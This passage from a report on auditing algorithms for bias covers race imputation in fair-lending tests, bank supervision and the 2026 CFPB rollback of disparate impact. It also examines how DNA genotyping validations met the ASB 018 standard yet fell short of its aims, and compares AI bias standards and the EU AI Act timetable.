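| Splits each person between the groups (weighting) | 3.2 points |
| Finds the two group approval rates that would produce both neighbourhoods' rates (regression) | 20 points |

The correct figure is 3.2 points if the lender treats neighbours alike whatever their group, but 20 points if it approves 80% of A and 60% of B wherever they live. Both lenders would produce the same data, so the auditor cannot tell them apart without knowing people's race or assuming something about how the lender behaves.

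Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), researchers at the vendor Stratyfy, prefer the regression. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* shows that it gives the right answer on average if name and address affect approval only through race. Address often affects approval in other ways, so they suggest inferring race from the surname alone. In a partly simulated test on mortgage data from Los Angeles, their approach cut the typical error in the Black-white impact ratio from 10.6 to 2.2 percentage points compared with standard weighting, although they also adjusted the race probabilities for income. When the assumption fails badly, the regression can give an impossible result, such as the 250-point gap in Chen and colleagues' example. A milder failure would produce a wrong answer that looked plausible.

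Studies of real loans have found that imputing race can overstate or understate disparities. *Imputing Race* (Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez, 2026) examined 267,212 pandemic loans to small businesses whose owners had reported their race, and compared how often each group borrowed from online "fintech" lenders. A version of the CFPB's method that also uses first names overstated the gap between Hispanic and white owners by more than 40%, while a machine-learning tool called NamePrism understated it by about 30%. The standard surname-and-address method got the direction of the gap between Hispanic and Asian owners wrong. The version with first names was the best overall at classifying individuals but the worst of seven methods at estimating two of the six gaps, so high accuracy in classifying individuals is a poor reason to trust a measured disparity.

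Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) explain in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* that each guessed racial group contains some members of the others, which tends to pull the groups' average outcomes together even when most guesses are right. In data on car insurance in North Carolina, they found that errors in guessing race also varied with neighbourhood wealth and racial mix, which could shrink or enlarge a measured gap.

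Chen and colleagues note that the CFPB's method supported a $98 million fine against a large car lender, and that critics objected because mortgage studies had found that it exaggerated disparities. But Fisher and colleagues cite a study of small business loans in which weighting gave an approval gap of 1.4 percentage points and a method using photographs gave one of 2.3. An auditor who must infer race could at least report the gap under several methods and state the assumption behind each.

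### What routine examination changed

In employment, the EEOC relies almost entirely on complaints, as New York City does with its audit law. Borrowers can also complain or sue, but financial regulators routinely send examiners to lenders' offices even without a complaint or suspicion of discrimination. The examiners can tell a lender to fix weaknesses in its programme, and if it does not, the regulator can start formal enforcement.

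Participants told Black and colleagues that these examinations influenced their work more than lawsuits did. One bank lawyer said the bank searched for fairer models and documented the search mostly to avoid "an unpleasant fair lending exam". Without the legal risk, the lawyer said, "we wouldn't even do this review". A participant who knew the insurance industry had seen no regular bias testing there and did not expect any until the law required it.

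Supervision produced what Black and colleagues call a floor of practice. Every participant who worked at a regulated lender described a dedicated fair lending team, and nearly all said they were expected to test their models and had procedures for doing so. But regulators never specified which measure to use, how large a disparity was too large, or how much accuracy a lender should give up to reduce it. Practice above the floor therefore varies widely. An engineer who had also worked as a regulator doubted that any two institutions did this work the same way.

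Testing can also be quite limited. A lawyer at one bank said that it often ran no statistical tests on ordinary models built from standard credit data. The bank was confident that it could justify such models as common practice, and was not sure what it would change if it found a disparity. For these models, an examiner would find a team and a policy, but often no test results. Another participant said that lenders mostly tested for race and sex because regulators had seemed satisfied with that, although the law also protects age, religion and marital status.

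Demographic inference is the main exception to this variety. The CFPB's 2014 paper did not require anyone to use its method, but many lenders adopted the method once they knew the regulator accepted it. This is some of the best evidence in the study that published guidance can standardise practice. The drawback was that lenders with an accepted way to guess borrowers' race had less reason to ask them. Many lenders also kept using drop-one analysis after their own engineers considered it obsolete, because regulators had never objected.

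Participants disagreed about whether they wanted more guidance. Some wanted an official figure for the acceptable loss of accuracy because it would have ended many internal arguments. Others had used the lack of guidance to try better methods. One engineer's firm searched widely through possible model designs, and its lawyers approved because it used demographic data only to compare finished models. If a regulator had prescribed drop-one analysis in 2010, the firm might not have been able to do this.

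### Business decisions and legal worries

The fair lending team only advises the business side, so an executive can reject a fairer model as too expensive and accept the legal risk of keeping the original. One participant called the argument over how much accuracy to give up "the source of half of my misery in life".

Many lenders measure accuracy with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the share of defaulters and the share of good borrowers who fall below the same score. At 0.50, a lender could, for example, turn away 70% of future defaulters along with 20% of those who would repay. At 0.49, it might turn away 69% of the defaulters and the same 20% of good borrowers. One participant described modellers who would reject a fairer alternative at 0.49 because the original scored 0.50. That is a drop of 2%, yet some lenders let a model in use deteriorate by 2.5% or 5% before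 they retrain it. The participant could not see why lenders would refuse to reduce discrimination over a loss they consider too small to affect safety.

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, lenders could keep a practice with a disparate impact if it met a legitimate business need, and several participants understood this to mean that lenders need not lose money. Some firms would accept a fairer model only if it was just as accurate, and a former regulator questioned whether the profit motive justified that rule. Lenders often put their effort into justifying a model rather than searching for a fairer one. If a model has a disparate impact, the team writes a memo for the regulator that lists the variables, the test results, any fairer models it found and the reasons for rejecting them. A careful examiner could learn a lot from such a memo, but lenders may also benefit more from good paperwork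 than from a good search.

Fear of disparate treatment claims also weakens the search. Many lenders keep all data on race and sex away from the people who build models, and some withhold the test results too. One engineer described developers who were told to change a model but not what was wrong with it. Another bank lets developers run a tool that estimates disparities without revealing anyone's race, but limits the number of runs, because a developer who ran it 150 times might work out the demographics. Lenders also avoid most of the methods researchers have developed for reducing bias, because these use race data during training. Black and colleagues think this reading of the law is too strict, but leave the legal argument to others. Some lenders have begun to let designated people on the development team do the testing, which should at least save time.

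### How far the interviews carry

The study is good evidence about why lenders test. People from different sides of the industry gave similar accounts, and many criticized their own employers, which makes it less likely that they were just trying to make those employers look good. But the researchers found some participants through their own contacts, and interviewed nobody from a smaller lender or a state regulator.

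They also did not compare outcomes, such as approval rates or prices, before and after examinations began, or between lenders that faced examinations and lenders that did not. Supervision may have produced a great deal of testing without reducing discrimination much, and the accounts of zero tolerance for lost accuracy suggest that this happened at some firms. The contrast with unregulated companies is informal too, since it rests on earlier research and participants' impressions. Apart from supervision, testing is easier for lenders than for employers because lenders have decades of experience with scoring and find out whether borrowers repay.

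Fair lending examinations also leave out companies that sell credit scores but do not lend. One engineer explained that a lender could justify a disparity by pointing out that Black applicants had lower FICO scores (a widely used type of credit score) and a higher observed default rate. The lender's examiner may accept this, and no fair lending examiner inspects the company that sells the score.

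Secrecy is a further limit. Lenders may speak more openly to examiners because the process is confidential, but researchers, borrowers and other lenders cannot see what the examiners found or which methods they accepted. They may also have no way to check a lender's tests themselves.

### The federal retreat of 2025 and 2026

Examiners have wide discretion, and their priorities change with the administration. In 2025 the CFPB announced in a memo that it would no longer examine lenders for bias or take enforcement action based on statistical evidence alone. That would have ended most scrutiny of disparate impact without any change to the rules. An executive order that year suggested that disparate-impact liability was unconstitutional.

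The CFPB then removed disparate impact from Regulation B, in a final rule published on 22 April 2026 and in force since 21 July. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, the rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit and restricts special purpose credit programmes, which lenders can use to offer credit to disadvantaged groups.

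The CFPB relies mainly on the wording of the statute, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics. KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026) reports that the agency takes this phrase to exclude the effects of an action. The agency also points to the executive orders on the subject. Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* adds that the Supreme Court has not recognised disparate-impact claims under every discrimination law. That is true, but Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently found that this statute allows them. Although the agency can change its regulation and stop enforcing disparate impact, the statute stays the same, and Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will accept the new reading.

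On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League, a civil rights group, and an association of community developers in Massachusetts sued to overturn the rule. It was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. In *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from one of the organisations representing the plaintiffs, Rouzer (2026) sets out their objections that applicants of color are still denied mortgages more often than white applicants with similar credit scores and incomes, and that AI-based products may discriminate in "new and disguised ways". The second objection matters for testing because a model can produce unjustified disparities that nobody intended, and an examiner who looks only for intent will probably miss them.

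Disparate impact still applies to mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, and American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* notes that California, Massachusetts and New Jersey keep strict state rules. The industry is contesting some of these rules. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reports lenders' argument that the rule pushes them towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids. The fair lending teams had the same worry in the interviews.

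Participants gave good reasons to expect less testing now. They said examinations motivated them more than lawsuits did, and one lawyer warned that testing without a legal mandate could create legal risk, the same worry that keeps some employers from commissioning audits. But the interviews took place before the new rule, so they cannot show what lenders have done since. Interviewing the same teams again would be a fairly direct way to check whether the examiners kept the testing going.

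## DNA software, where audits met a written standard and still fell short

Some fair lending teams wanted regulators to write down what they expected. US forensic laboratories have had a written standard for testing their DNA software since 2020. The tests cover reliability rather than discrimination, so laboratories check whether the software gives correct answers but don't compare results across racial groups. The case is still useful for bias auditors because researchers have compared what laboratories did with what the standard was meant to achieve.

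### From a mixed sample to a likelihood ratio

Probabilistic genotyping software interprets DNA samples that are too complicated to compare by eye, usually because several people touched the same object. In one case, Pennsylvania police found a gun in a bag with Hunter Anderson's ID. The state laboratory found several people's DNA on the gun and could not say whether Anderson's was there. The police sent the data to a private company, Cybergenetics, whose program TrueAllele calculated a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion.

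The ratio compares two explanations of the same data:

$$\text{LR} = \frac{\text{probability of the DNA data if the suspect contributed}}{\text{probability of the DNA data if an unknown person did instead}}$$

A ratio above 1 supports the view that the suspect's DNA is in the sample, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. Suppose a stain comes from one person and matches the suspect at ten places in the genome. If one unrelated person in 20 would match at each place, the ratio is ten 20s multiplied together, or about 10 trillion. Mixtures are harder because people's DNA overlaps and some of it may be missing, so the program has to consider many possible combinations of DNA. An analyst also has to estimate how many people contributed, and a wrong estimate can change the answer.

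Before using such a program in real cases, a laboratory must carry out an internal validation. It runs the program on samples from known contributors to find out which kinds the program handles reliably. It might conclude, for example, that it should not use the program on mixtures of DNA from more than four people. Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, treat internal validation as a kind of audit. It is closest to a first-party audit, since the laboratory is testing a tool it plans to use.

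### How courts use compliance

The standard for these validations is ASB 018, *Standard for Validation of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* (2020), from the American Academy of Forensic Sciences' Standards Board. When a federal judge decides whether expert evidence is reliable enough for a jury to hear, one factor is whether standards govern the method.

Anderson asked the court to exclude the DNA evidence. Cybergenetics responded with a document explaining, paragraph by paragraph, how TrueAllele complied with ASB 018, and the trial judge accepted it (Brann (2023), in *United States v. Anderson*). ASB 018 requires, for instance, that a laboratory check its settings on new data. Cybergenetics wrote that it does "sufficient testing" on a variety of data sets, and Brann found that this unrefuted statement "seemingly satisfies" the requirement. In a later version, *Standard for Validation of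 Probabilistic Genotyping Systems TrueAllele Casework System* (2023), Cybergenetics answers five requirements with "These studies have been conducted" and a reference to a list of studies organized under different guidelines.

The appeals court agreed with the trial judge in March 2026. Bove (2026), in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, counted the existence of standards in TrueAllele's favour and left disputes about compliance to cross-examination at trial. Because Anderson had already pleaded guilty, that cross-examination never happened. But compliance was only one of five factors, and the court might well have allowed the evidence without it.

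Validation can also help defendants if the laboratory has established limits. Jin and colleagues cite two federal cases in which courts excluded results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had validated. One involved a comforter that six relatives had used. The court also faulted the government for not giving the laboratory necessary facts, according to the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers' page *United States v. Tyler Scott Johnston*.

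### Five reports and five stages

Jin and colleagues found five validation reports in a public repository: two from New York City's medical examiner (2016 and 2021) and one each from Colorado (2018), Palm Beach (2019) and Maryland (2024). All of them concern STRmix, TrueAllele's main competitor. The researchers evaluated the standard in four steps:

1. They listed everything a laboratory "shall" do in an internal validation and turned each item into a question. Where the wording was ambiguous, they chose the most permissive reading.
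2. They searched each report for a passage that would satisfy each question.
3. They worked out the standard's aims from its text and an official factsheet, and sorted them into five stages of an audit: scope, choice of standards, performance analysis, judgment and communication.
4. They compared the reports with those aims, then returned to the wording to see what had allowed the gaps.

On the permissive reading, all five reports complied. All five also fell short of the standard's aims.

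The standard treats the analyst's inputs as something to evaluate, but Palm Beach and Maryland gave the software the true number of contributors, which nobody knows in a real case. In New York's 2021 report, analysts underestimated the number of people in 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and the software's results then wrongly favored excluding several true contributors. The report claims that a trained analyst would notice certain odd results and correct them, but the laboratory did not test this. In Colorado, the developer supplied the summary and data files, so the people who chose the inputs may not have worked at the laboratory.

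A laboratory should also decide in advance what performance it will accept. Maryland found that the false positive rate could reach 1.3% and the false negative rate 16%, and concluded that the software had performed "as expected", although it had not stated what it expected. All five reports stated that the ratio for a true contributor "should be high", without defining "high".

The laboratories do have a point when they call some false positives expected. Even a perfect program gives a few innocent people a ratio above 1, because they happen to share some of the DNA in the mixture. But there is a limit to how often this should happen. For a perfect program, the average ratio among unrelated people who did not contribute is exactly 1. If more than one in 1,000 of them had a ratio of 1,000 or higher, those people alone would push the average above 1. In general,

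$$\text{share of unrelated non-contributors with a ratio of at least } x \;\le\; \frac{1}{x}$$

A laboratory could therefore write down beforehand that, of 10,000 such people, no more than about ten should reach 1,000. If 50 did, something would be wrong. The limit does not apply to relatives of a contributor, who share more DNA, so a laboratory has to test them separately. Colorado and Maryland made mixtures of relatives' DNA for this purpose. The other reports mention only "varying" amounts of shared DNA, which any set of mixtures would have.

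The laboratories often tested few or easy samples in the performance analysis. All five measured accuracy only on DNA from one person, although ASB 018 also allows simple two-person mixtures. Maryland used one four-person sample to check whether repeated runs gave similar ratios, while New York's 2021 study used eight samples with two to five contributors. Maryland tested 17 five-person mixtures to measure error rates, and New York tested 40. No report explains why its number of samples was enough. Even with no errors in 17 mixtures, the true error rate could be as high as about 16%, compared with 7% for 40 mixtures (at 95% confidence, counting each mixture once).

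None of the laboratories used the errors it found to rule out any type of sample, which is the judgment courts most need. After several false negatives, Colorado advised its analysts to "exhibit caution" in such situations. New York's 2021 report treats ratios between 0.001 and 1,000 as uninformative, which is sensible because most chance matches produce low ratios. But the laboratory could still report a very high false ratio from a type of sample that the software handles badly.

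The reports also leave out details that an outsider would need to check them. New York's 2016 report states that non-contributors got zero or very low ratios, but its graphs show several false positives. The report does not give their exact values, so a defence expert could not tell how serious the errors were.

### How the wording allowed this

ASB 018's definition of validation mentions "predetermined specifications", but the standard does not require a laboratory to write any. It also does not define "limitations" or require a laboratory to state the ones it finds. Its definition of the system covers software and hardware but not the analyst.

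Many requirements use verbs such as "address" and "consider", which set no minimum amount of work. The table shows how little would satisfy some of these requirements.

| Requirement | Enough to comply, on the most permissive reading |
|---|---|
| The laboratory "shall validate" the system | The laboratory had some part in conducting or reviewing the study |
| It "shall perform sufficient studies" to address variability | One test with two samples that capture one source of variability |
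| Studies "shall include evaluating user input parameters" | Any experiment that changes an input |
| Studies "shall also consider the effect" of a wrong number of contributors | Any look at how a wrong number affects the software's behaviour |
| The laboratory shall evaluate "appropriate sample types" for its intended use | A claim anywhere in the report that the samples were appropriate |

The standard also has separate requirements for accuracy and error rates and for the analyst's inputs, though these should be tested together. A laboratory can meet the first by measuring error rates with the true number of contributors, and the second by changing that number in a separate experiment and noting whether the likelihood ratios rise or fall. It still wouldn't know how many errors result when its analysts estimate the number wrongly, which a court would want to know.

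The standard also requires "these studies" to include samples that represent the laboratory's casework, but the phrase could mean the whole validation or each experiment within it. If it means the whole validation, a laboratory can test for consistency on a single mixture. And the laboratory never has to state what range of casework it has in mind, so nobody can check whether the samples represent it.

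The standard requires laboratories to document their validations, but it describes letting outsiders evaluate and reproduce the work as "incumbent upon" the laboratory. In ordinary English that phrase means a duty, but standards normally use "shall" for binding requirements.

### The case for flexible wording

In its replies to public comments on a draft, the AAFS Standards Board quotes a commenter who feared that laboratories could meet the standard with "wholly inadequate" studies. The board replied that it could not act on the comment because it gave no specifics. That was fair under the board's rules, which required each commenter to propose a change. Other commenters did propose changes, such as compulsory tests on relatives' DNA, but the board rejected several of these because further requirements would be "overly proscriptive" (presumably meaning prescriptive).

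Its best argument was that laboratories need different numbers of samples. A laboratory might test a few four-person mixtures, see that they are too difficult and decide never to interpret them. It needs far fewer samples than one that plans to use them as evidence, so a single minimum would be too high for the first or too low for the second. A detailed rule can also remain in force after the method it was written for has become obsolete. One lending engineer had the same worry about drop-one analysis.

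But the commenter had offered the board a choice between a minimum number and a rule for how a laboratory must decide whether it has enough. In its reply, the board explained only why it could not set a number. Jin and colleagues take up the second option. Each laboratory would choose its own range of samples and its own definition of acceptable performance, but would have to state both in a form that the results could contradict. This seems logically right to me, since it keeps nearly all the flexibility the board wanted and gives outsiders something to check.

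The board did strengthen some duties. The AAFS Standards Board's *Approval of ASB 018* records that, in the second round of comments, the board changed "should" to "shall" in the requirement about the number of contributors. But the published text only requires laboratories to "consider" the effect of a wrong number. The board also refused to apply the standard to earlier validations and only advises laboratories to review them. None of the three laboratories whose reports predate the standard had added an updated report to the repository.

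### How to write and test a better standard

Jin and colleagues make three recommendations to people who write audit standards:

- Spell out the intended outcome of each stage of the audit, then check whether the requirements would secure it.
- Specify who must do what, the minimum work, and any intermediate steps on which other requirements depend.
- Write the standard together with people other than its users. For DNA software, this should include defence lawyers, who have a reason to look for weaknesses.

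For the last recommendation to work, critics would need some power over the final text as well as a chance to comment. Commenters asked for several of the missing requirements before publication, and the board rejected those requests.

The researchers' four steps are also an easy way to test a draft standard, since anyone can write down the least that would satisfy each requirement. But every report passed their compliance check, so the exercise cannot show how bad an audit must be to fail. A tougher test would be to give several assessors the same reports, some with deliberate flaws, and see which ones they reject and whether they agree.

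### What five reports can support

The evidence about the wording is stronger than the evidence about laboratories in general. STRmix's developers count 91 US laboratories that use the program, and the five reports come from four of them. Laboratories choose whether to put their reports in the repository. The similarities between the reports may also come from a template the developers supply.

Only Maryland claimed to comply with ASB 018, so the study shows that a laboratory could comply without changing its old practices, but not that the standard has had no effect. The Texas Forensic Science Commission's *OSAC Registry Standard Details* lists a state laboratory in Austin that had only partly implemented the standard from October 2023 until May 2025, with the annex's passage on documentation among the missing provisions. Jin and colleagues treated the main documentation requirement as met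 once a report existed, but this laboratory evidently thought the standard required more than that.

An outside reader can also miss work that a laboratory did but did not report, and an official assessor might read the requirements more strictly. The aims are partly the researchers' interpretation, based on AAFS's *Factsheet for ANSI/ASB Standard 018*, which warns that factsheets are not meant to interpret a standard. It also calls ASB 018 a "minimum standard of practice" and adds that more tests may be necessary. (AAFS dropped the word "minimum" in 2023 but kept the warning about more tests.) A judge who treats compliance as proof of a good validation is therefore assuming more than the standard's publisher promised.

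Two of the paper's five authors often testify as expert witnesses about this software, and one of them, Nathaniel Adams, testified for Anderson. They disclose this work, and readers can check the paper's quotations against the public reports. Still, their experience influenced which practices the team looked for, and someone who works for a crime laboratory might have judged the same passages more favorably. The study does not show that any laboratory reported a wrong result in a real case.

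### Which lessons carry over to bias audits

The lessons about drafting standards for DNA software apply almost unchanged to discrimination audits. New York City's hiring audits can also comply with the rules and still be incomplete. If a bias standard told auditors to "consider" small groups, they could comply by writing one sentence. A better standard would require them to state in advance which groups they will compare, how large a gap they will accept and the smallest gap their data could reveal.

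An audit of a hiring tool should also cover the choices of the people who use it, because a recruiter's choice of cut-off affects the result much as an analyst's estimate of the number of contributors affects a DNA result. An auditor with data on only a dozen Native American applicants should say that the audit does not support using the tool on that group, rather than print a ratio with a warning.

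The main difference between DNA software audits and bias audits is that a DNA laboratory can know the right answer. It mixes the samples itself, so it can count the software's errors. A bias auditor with records of real applicants seldom knows who was qualified. Paired tests come closer, because the two applications in each pair should get equal scores. People also agree that DNA software should not implicate someone who left no DNA, but not on which fairness measure a hiring tool should satisfy. A precisely worded standard can require an auditor to choose a measure and defend it, but it can't settle that disagreement.

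Bias audits also get less scrutiny from opponents than DNA software does. A criminal defendant has a lawyer, may hire an expert and can ask a judge to exclude the DNA evidence. A rejected job applicant may not know that a hiring tool was used, so a vague standard for hiring audits could go unchallenged for longer.

A laboratory can comply with ASB 018 without finding out whether its software makes more errors for some groups than for others. One commenter asked the AAFS Standards Board to require test samples from people who reflect the diversity of the United States, including mixtures from people of the same ethnicity and of different ones. In response, the board changed the text about relatives, but none of the numbered requirements in the published standard mentions ethnicity.

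## The frameworks on offer and what each leaves unsettled

DNA laboratories had one written standard for their software, whereas bias auditors can choose from many documents, and standards bodies are writing more. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (Ema, Sato and colleagues, 2023) reports that the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, had published 20 standards and was discussing another 31.

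Ema and colleagues were a University of Tokyo study group with several members from the accounting firm Deloitte. They argue that people who discuss AI audits often misunderstand each other because some mean a test of a model and others mean a review of the company that built it. They suggest first settling what an audit is supposed to prove. If it is supposed to prove fairness, everyone needs to agree on a definition of fairness beforehand. Most existing documents leave out that step. They explain how to look for bias, how a company should manage AI, who may certify the company, or how an auditor should work.

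### How to look for bias

Developers who follow IEEE 7003-2024, a voluntary standard on algorithmic bias, keep a record called a bias profile. It covers whom the system affects, how well the data represents them, and what risks the developers found and dealt with. The developers choose how to measure bias and how much is acceptable.

ISO and IEC have published two documents on bias. The first is a 2021 report, which Europe adopted as CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* (2023). It describes ways to measure bias at every stage from data collection to use, but a technical report only gives information. The second, ISO/IEC TS 12791 (2024), covers methods for reducing unwanted bias in models that classify things or predict numbers. It is a technical specification, which ranks below a full standard, as the Internet Policy Review article *Standardised bias?* points out. An auditor who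 follows the 2021 report can pick equal selection rates or equal error rates and truthfully call the measure recognised, so two auditors could both follow it and reach opposite conclusions about the same tool.

NIST, the US government's technical standards agency, takes a broader view, summarised by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the tech industry. A 2022 NIST report covers human and systemic bias as well as technical bias. In hiring, a model trained on too few women would have a technical bias. Recruiters who trust its scores too much would add a human one, and an industry that had long kept women out would be a source of systemic bias. NIST's *Risk Management Framework* (2023) recommends evaluating a system throughout its life, with both numbers and qualitative evidence, and documenting the trade-offs. Developers don't have to follow either document, and AI Now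 doubts that they would where it conflicts with business goals.

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are still drafting a bias standard to support the EU's AI Act. It is the document most likely to have legal force. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, lists the draft as prEN 18283, dated November 2026, two years after the project began. The standard will contain requirements as well as concepts and measures.

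According to the draft's abstract, the standard's subject includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". A provider develops or sells a system, and a deployer uses it. Suppose a vendor's specification mentions sex and ethnicity but not age. On a permissive reading, a tool that rejected most applicants over 50 would have no unwanted bias. Discrimination law does not depend on what the vendor wanted. The word "includes" leaves room for other kinds of bias, so the final requirements may close this gap. But the DNA laboratories showed how much wording like this can allow.

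### How a company manages AI, and who may certify it

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, requires an organisation to manage AI with a policy, clear responsibilities, a way to assess risks and effects on people, and internal audits. An outside body can certify that the organisation meets these requirements. The certificate covers the management system, so it doesn't mean that any particular tool is fair. Two certified vendors could sell tools with impact ratios of 0.95 and 0.5, provided that each had assessed the risks and followed its own procedures.

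The EU is getting its own standard, EN 18286, for companies that sell high-risk AI. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) shows that the final vote closed in June 2026 but that the standard is not yet harmonised, the status that would give it legal effect. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), an earlier draft, has an annex that matches it to ISO/IEC 42001, so companies certified to that standard should be able to reuse some of their work.

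ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets requirements for the bodies that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, including what their auditors must know. It builds on an older standard for certifiers, which bars the people who carried out an audit from deciding whether to grant the certificate. National accreditation bodies then check the certifiers. Bias auditing has no equivalent review of finished work. But ISO/IEC 42006 applies to audits of management systems, and these audits need not include any selection rates.

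### How to run an audit

In 2024 the UK Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, published an audit framework with a toolkit for AI. Organisations can use it to check whether they handle personal data lawfully and fairly. The regulator can also audit companies itself and compel them to cooperate, a power private auditors lack. The framework does not set an acceptable gap between groups.

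PolicyLink's *Civil Rights Audit Standards* give much more attention to the auditor. PolicyLink, an American research and advocacy organisation, published them in July 2024, after a committee of 11 business executives, civil rights experts, investors and worker advocates spent a year on them. A civil rights audit can cover a whole company, including its products, its political donations and any AI it uses for hiring or lending.

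There are nine standards:

1. The audit covers the whole company, or the auditor explains in the report why it does not.
2. Nobody on the audit team has a conflict of interest or has ever defended the company against a discrimination claim.
3. If investors or campaigners asked for the audit, the company tries to agree with them on its scope, timetable and auditor. Employees can talk to the auditor in confidence.
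4. The auditor gets the information and interviews needed, and the report states any important gaps.
5. The auditor examines original data rather than relying on the company's word, and lists the steps taken.
6. The company announces the audit within 30 days of settling on an auditor and a timetable, and publishes the report.
7. The audit normally takes no more than a year.
8. The company repeats it regularly.
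9. The board oversees the audit, and an independent auditor later checks whether the company carried out the recommendations.

These standards are nearly the opposite of New York's law, which prescribes a calculation in detail but gives the auditor no right to interview anyone and requires no response to the results. PolicyLink says a civil rights audit is not meant to be a disparate impact analysis of a company's employee data, although the auditor may look for general patterns. An auditor could therefore meet all nine standards without calculating an impact ratio.

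Some of the wording is also weaker than it looks. The fourth standard entitles the auditor to everything the auditor "reasonably determines is needed", but its guidance repeatedly refers to "agreed-upon" data, which lets the company influence which data the auditor gets. A company may leave out findings that expose it to legal risk, most obviously evidence of discrimination. The auditor attests that the audit followed the standards, but nobody else has to check that it did.

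PolicyLink sets no interval between audits. It expects most companies to need one every four to five years, though its standards allow for more frequent audits in fast-changing industries. Four to five years may suit a review of promotion policies, but it is far too long for a screening tool built on a language model, because the direction of the racial gap in OpenAI's models changed within 14 months in Gao and colleagues' test.

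Professional schemes certify people rather than audits. Since 2025, ISACA, an association of IT auditors, has offered an AI auditing credential to people who already hold certain audit qualifications. ForHumanity certifies auditors in its own criteria. CapEQ, an advisory firm that works with PolicyLink, ran a pilot course for civil rights auditors in 2024. A credential should help clients avoid the least competent auditors, but readers can infer little from it about the quality of a particular audit.

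### What the documents fix

The table compares these documents with the rules for New York's hiring audits.

| Document | Issuer and date | Status in December 2026 | Measure, threshold or sample size | Access for an outside auditor | Check on the finished audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7003-2024 | IEEE, 2024 | Voluntary standard | Developer chooses | No right | None |
| ISO/IEC TR 24027 | ISO and IEC, 2021 | Information only | Describes measures, requires none | No right | None |
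| ISO/IEC TS 12791 | ISO and IEC, 2024 | Voluntary specification | No fixed figures | No right | None |
| NIST bias report and risk framework | NIST, 2022 and 2023 | Voluntary guidance | None required | Framework endorses outside audits but gives no right | None |
| prEN 18283 (bias) | CEN and CENELEC, November 2026 | Draft | Open until the text is final | Open | Open |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC, 2023 | Voluntary, certifiable | Company sets its own | Certifier only, by contract | Certifier's review |
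| ISO/IEC 42006 | ISO and IEC, 2025 | Standard for certifiers | None for bias | Certifier only, by contract | Accreditation bodies check certifiers |
| UK audit framework | Information Commissioner's Office, 2024 | Guidance | None for bias | Regulator only | None for private audits |
| Civil rights audit standards | PolicyLink, July 2024 | Voluntary | None | Broad, but partly by agreement | Auditor's own attestation |
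| Auditors' credentials | ISACA, ForHumanity and others | Voluntary | None | No right | None |
| Local Law 144 rules | City of New York, 2023 | Binding | Impact ratio, with no threshold or minimum sample | No right | None |

None of the finished documents sets a threshold or a minimum sample size for a bias test. Only New York's rules require a particular measure. A company could follow several of the others and still produce no figure that readers could compare with another company's.

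### The European timetable

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, treats AI for hiring and credit assessment as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must have ways to detect, prevent and correct biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination or other harms. The Act doesn't specify how to measure bias or how small a gap between groups has to be. It largely leaves this to harmonised standards, which the European Commission requests and then lists in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity", as the commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* explains. This means regulators assume the company has met the requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence to the contrary.

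These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the standards were late. In September 2025 the standards bodies stopped accepting new AI projects unrelated to the Commission's request, according to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)'s *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025). In October they adopted emergency measures, one of which lets a draft skip its final vote if the public consultation goes well. In November the Commission proposed making the start of the duties depend on when the standards were ready, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025).

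The final amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), sets fixed dates instead. The duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists by name. The National Law Review notes that these include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the duties apply from 2 August 2028.

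Because the compliance dates are fixed, vendors of hiring tools may have to comply before the bias standard is ready. The remaining steps can be slow, as they have been for other standards. The committee finished its risk management draft in December 2025, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026), but the German consultation did not open until 11 September 2026 and ran until 11 November (DIN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). The quality management standard was out for consultation in 2025 and still lacks harmonised status. The bias standard was still a draft in November 2026. It could be ready by December 2027, but vendors would have little time to apply it.

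If a provider puts a system on the market before the deadline, it can keep selling that system without meeting the new requirements until the design changes significantly. This could discourage vendors from replacing a biased model with a fairer one, because the replacement would have to meet all the new requirements.

### Who needs an outside assessor

Few systems will need an outside assessor under the Act, although Ema and colleagues, writing before it was final, understood it to require reports from independent auditors for high-risk systems. Of the uses the Act lists by name, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, can need one, and their providers can assess themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards. Products with AI inside them do not automatically need one either, because manufacturers can continue to rely on harmonised standards where the product law allows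 it.

A vendor of hiring or lending software will therefore assess its own product, a first-party audit whose results the public may never see.

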